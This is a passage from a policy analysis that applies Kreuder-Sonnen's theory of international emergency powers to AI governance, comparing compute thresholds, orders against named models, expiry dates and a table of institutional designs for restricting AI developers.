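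Some emergency powers shrink over time. E-International Relations' *International Organizations' Emergency Powers*, which summarises Kreuder-Sonnen's later book, contrasts the Security Council's lasting power to legislate with its blacklists of terror suspects, which punished named people who had no way to appeal. In 2008, the EU's highest court struck down European measures that enforced the blacklists, and the Security Council gradually accepted limits. According to the book, a power is more likely to last if the crisis continues, the measures seem to work and they don't violate widely accepted individual rights.

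Under this theory, a lower compute threshold for everyone is more likely to outlast the invented emergency than an order against one named model. The order resembles a blacklist, because the company can show a specific harm and go to court. The threshold resembles legislation. Each developer loses less under it, and the general fear of AI may persist.

The part about powerful states may not apply here, because in most of Kreuder-Sonnen's cases those states directed the emergency powers at others. A restriction on an American or Chinese developer would target a great power, which would try to end the restriction and weaken the trigger afterwards. A restriction on a developer in a smaller country would face no such opponent. Restrictions on American and Chinese developers would therefore probably end too early, while restrictions on everyone else would last too long.

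A veto can keep an open-ended restriction in place, as Iran has found, whereas a restriction that needs renewal lapses if the renewal is vetoed. An expiry date therefore counteracts the tendency towards permanence, provided that the director-general cannot reissue the order on day 31. These predictions rest on a few crises at a few organisations, and Kreuder-Sonnen describes a tendency that may not hold in every case.

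### The designs against the four tests

The speeds below come from the invented case and depend on its assumptions. The other entries draw on the existing regimes as well.

The combination has a weakness that the table does not show, because both the panel and the director-general must act before a restriction takes effect. If each responds to nine out of ten real dangers, and their failures are unrelated, about one danger in five never leads to a restriction, compared with one in ten if the director-general acts alone. A treaty could let the director-general act before the panel in urgent cases, as WHO's director-general did over Ebola in May 2026, but the panel would then be a weaker check.

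| Design | Speed | Legitimacy | Great-power acceptance | Resistance to capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director-general alone | 2 days | Weak unless the treaty requires published reasons and a hearing | Low without a veto over extension | Weak, since a large contributor can campaign for dismissal, as in Bustani's case |
| Binding scientific panel | 8 days, if the developer gives access | Strong on the facts, weak on whether a halt is worth its cost | Low, with no existing model for AI | Moderate, since many members must agree but some may have industry ties |
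| Executive council | 12 days, too late in this case | Strong if all parties elect the members | Moderate, since both powers accept majority votes on chemical weapons but have less at stake there | Moderate, since no state controls a majority but allies vote together |
| Group of three parties | 6 days, if three governments are willing | Weak for states outside the group | Very low for restrictions on their own companies | Weak against states that want to hold back a rival |
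| Panel alerts, director-general restricts, council confirms | 5 days | Strong if each body publishes its reasons | Low with majority confirmation, higher with a double veto | Strong against unjustified restrictions, weaker against inaction |
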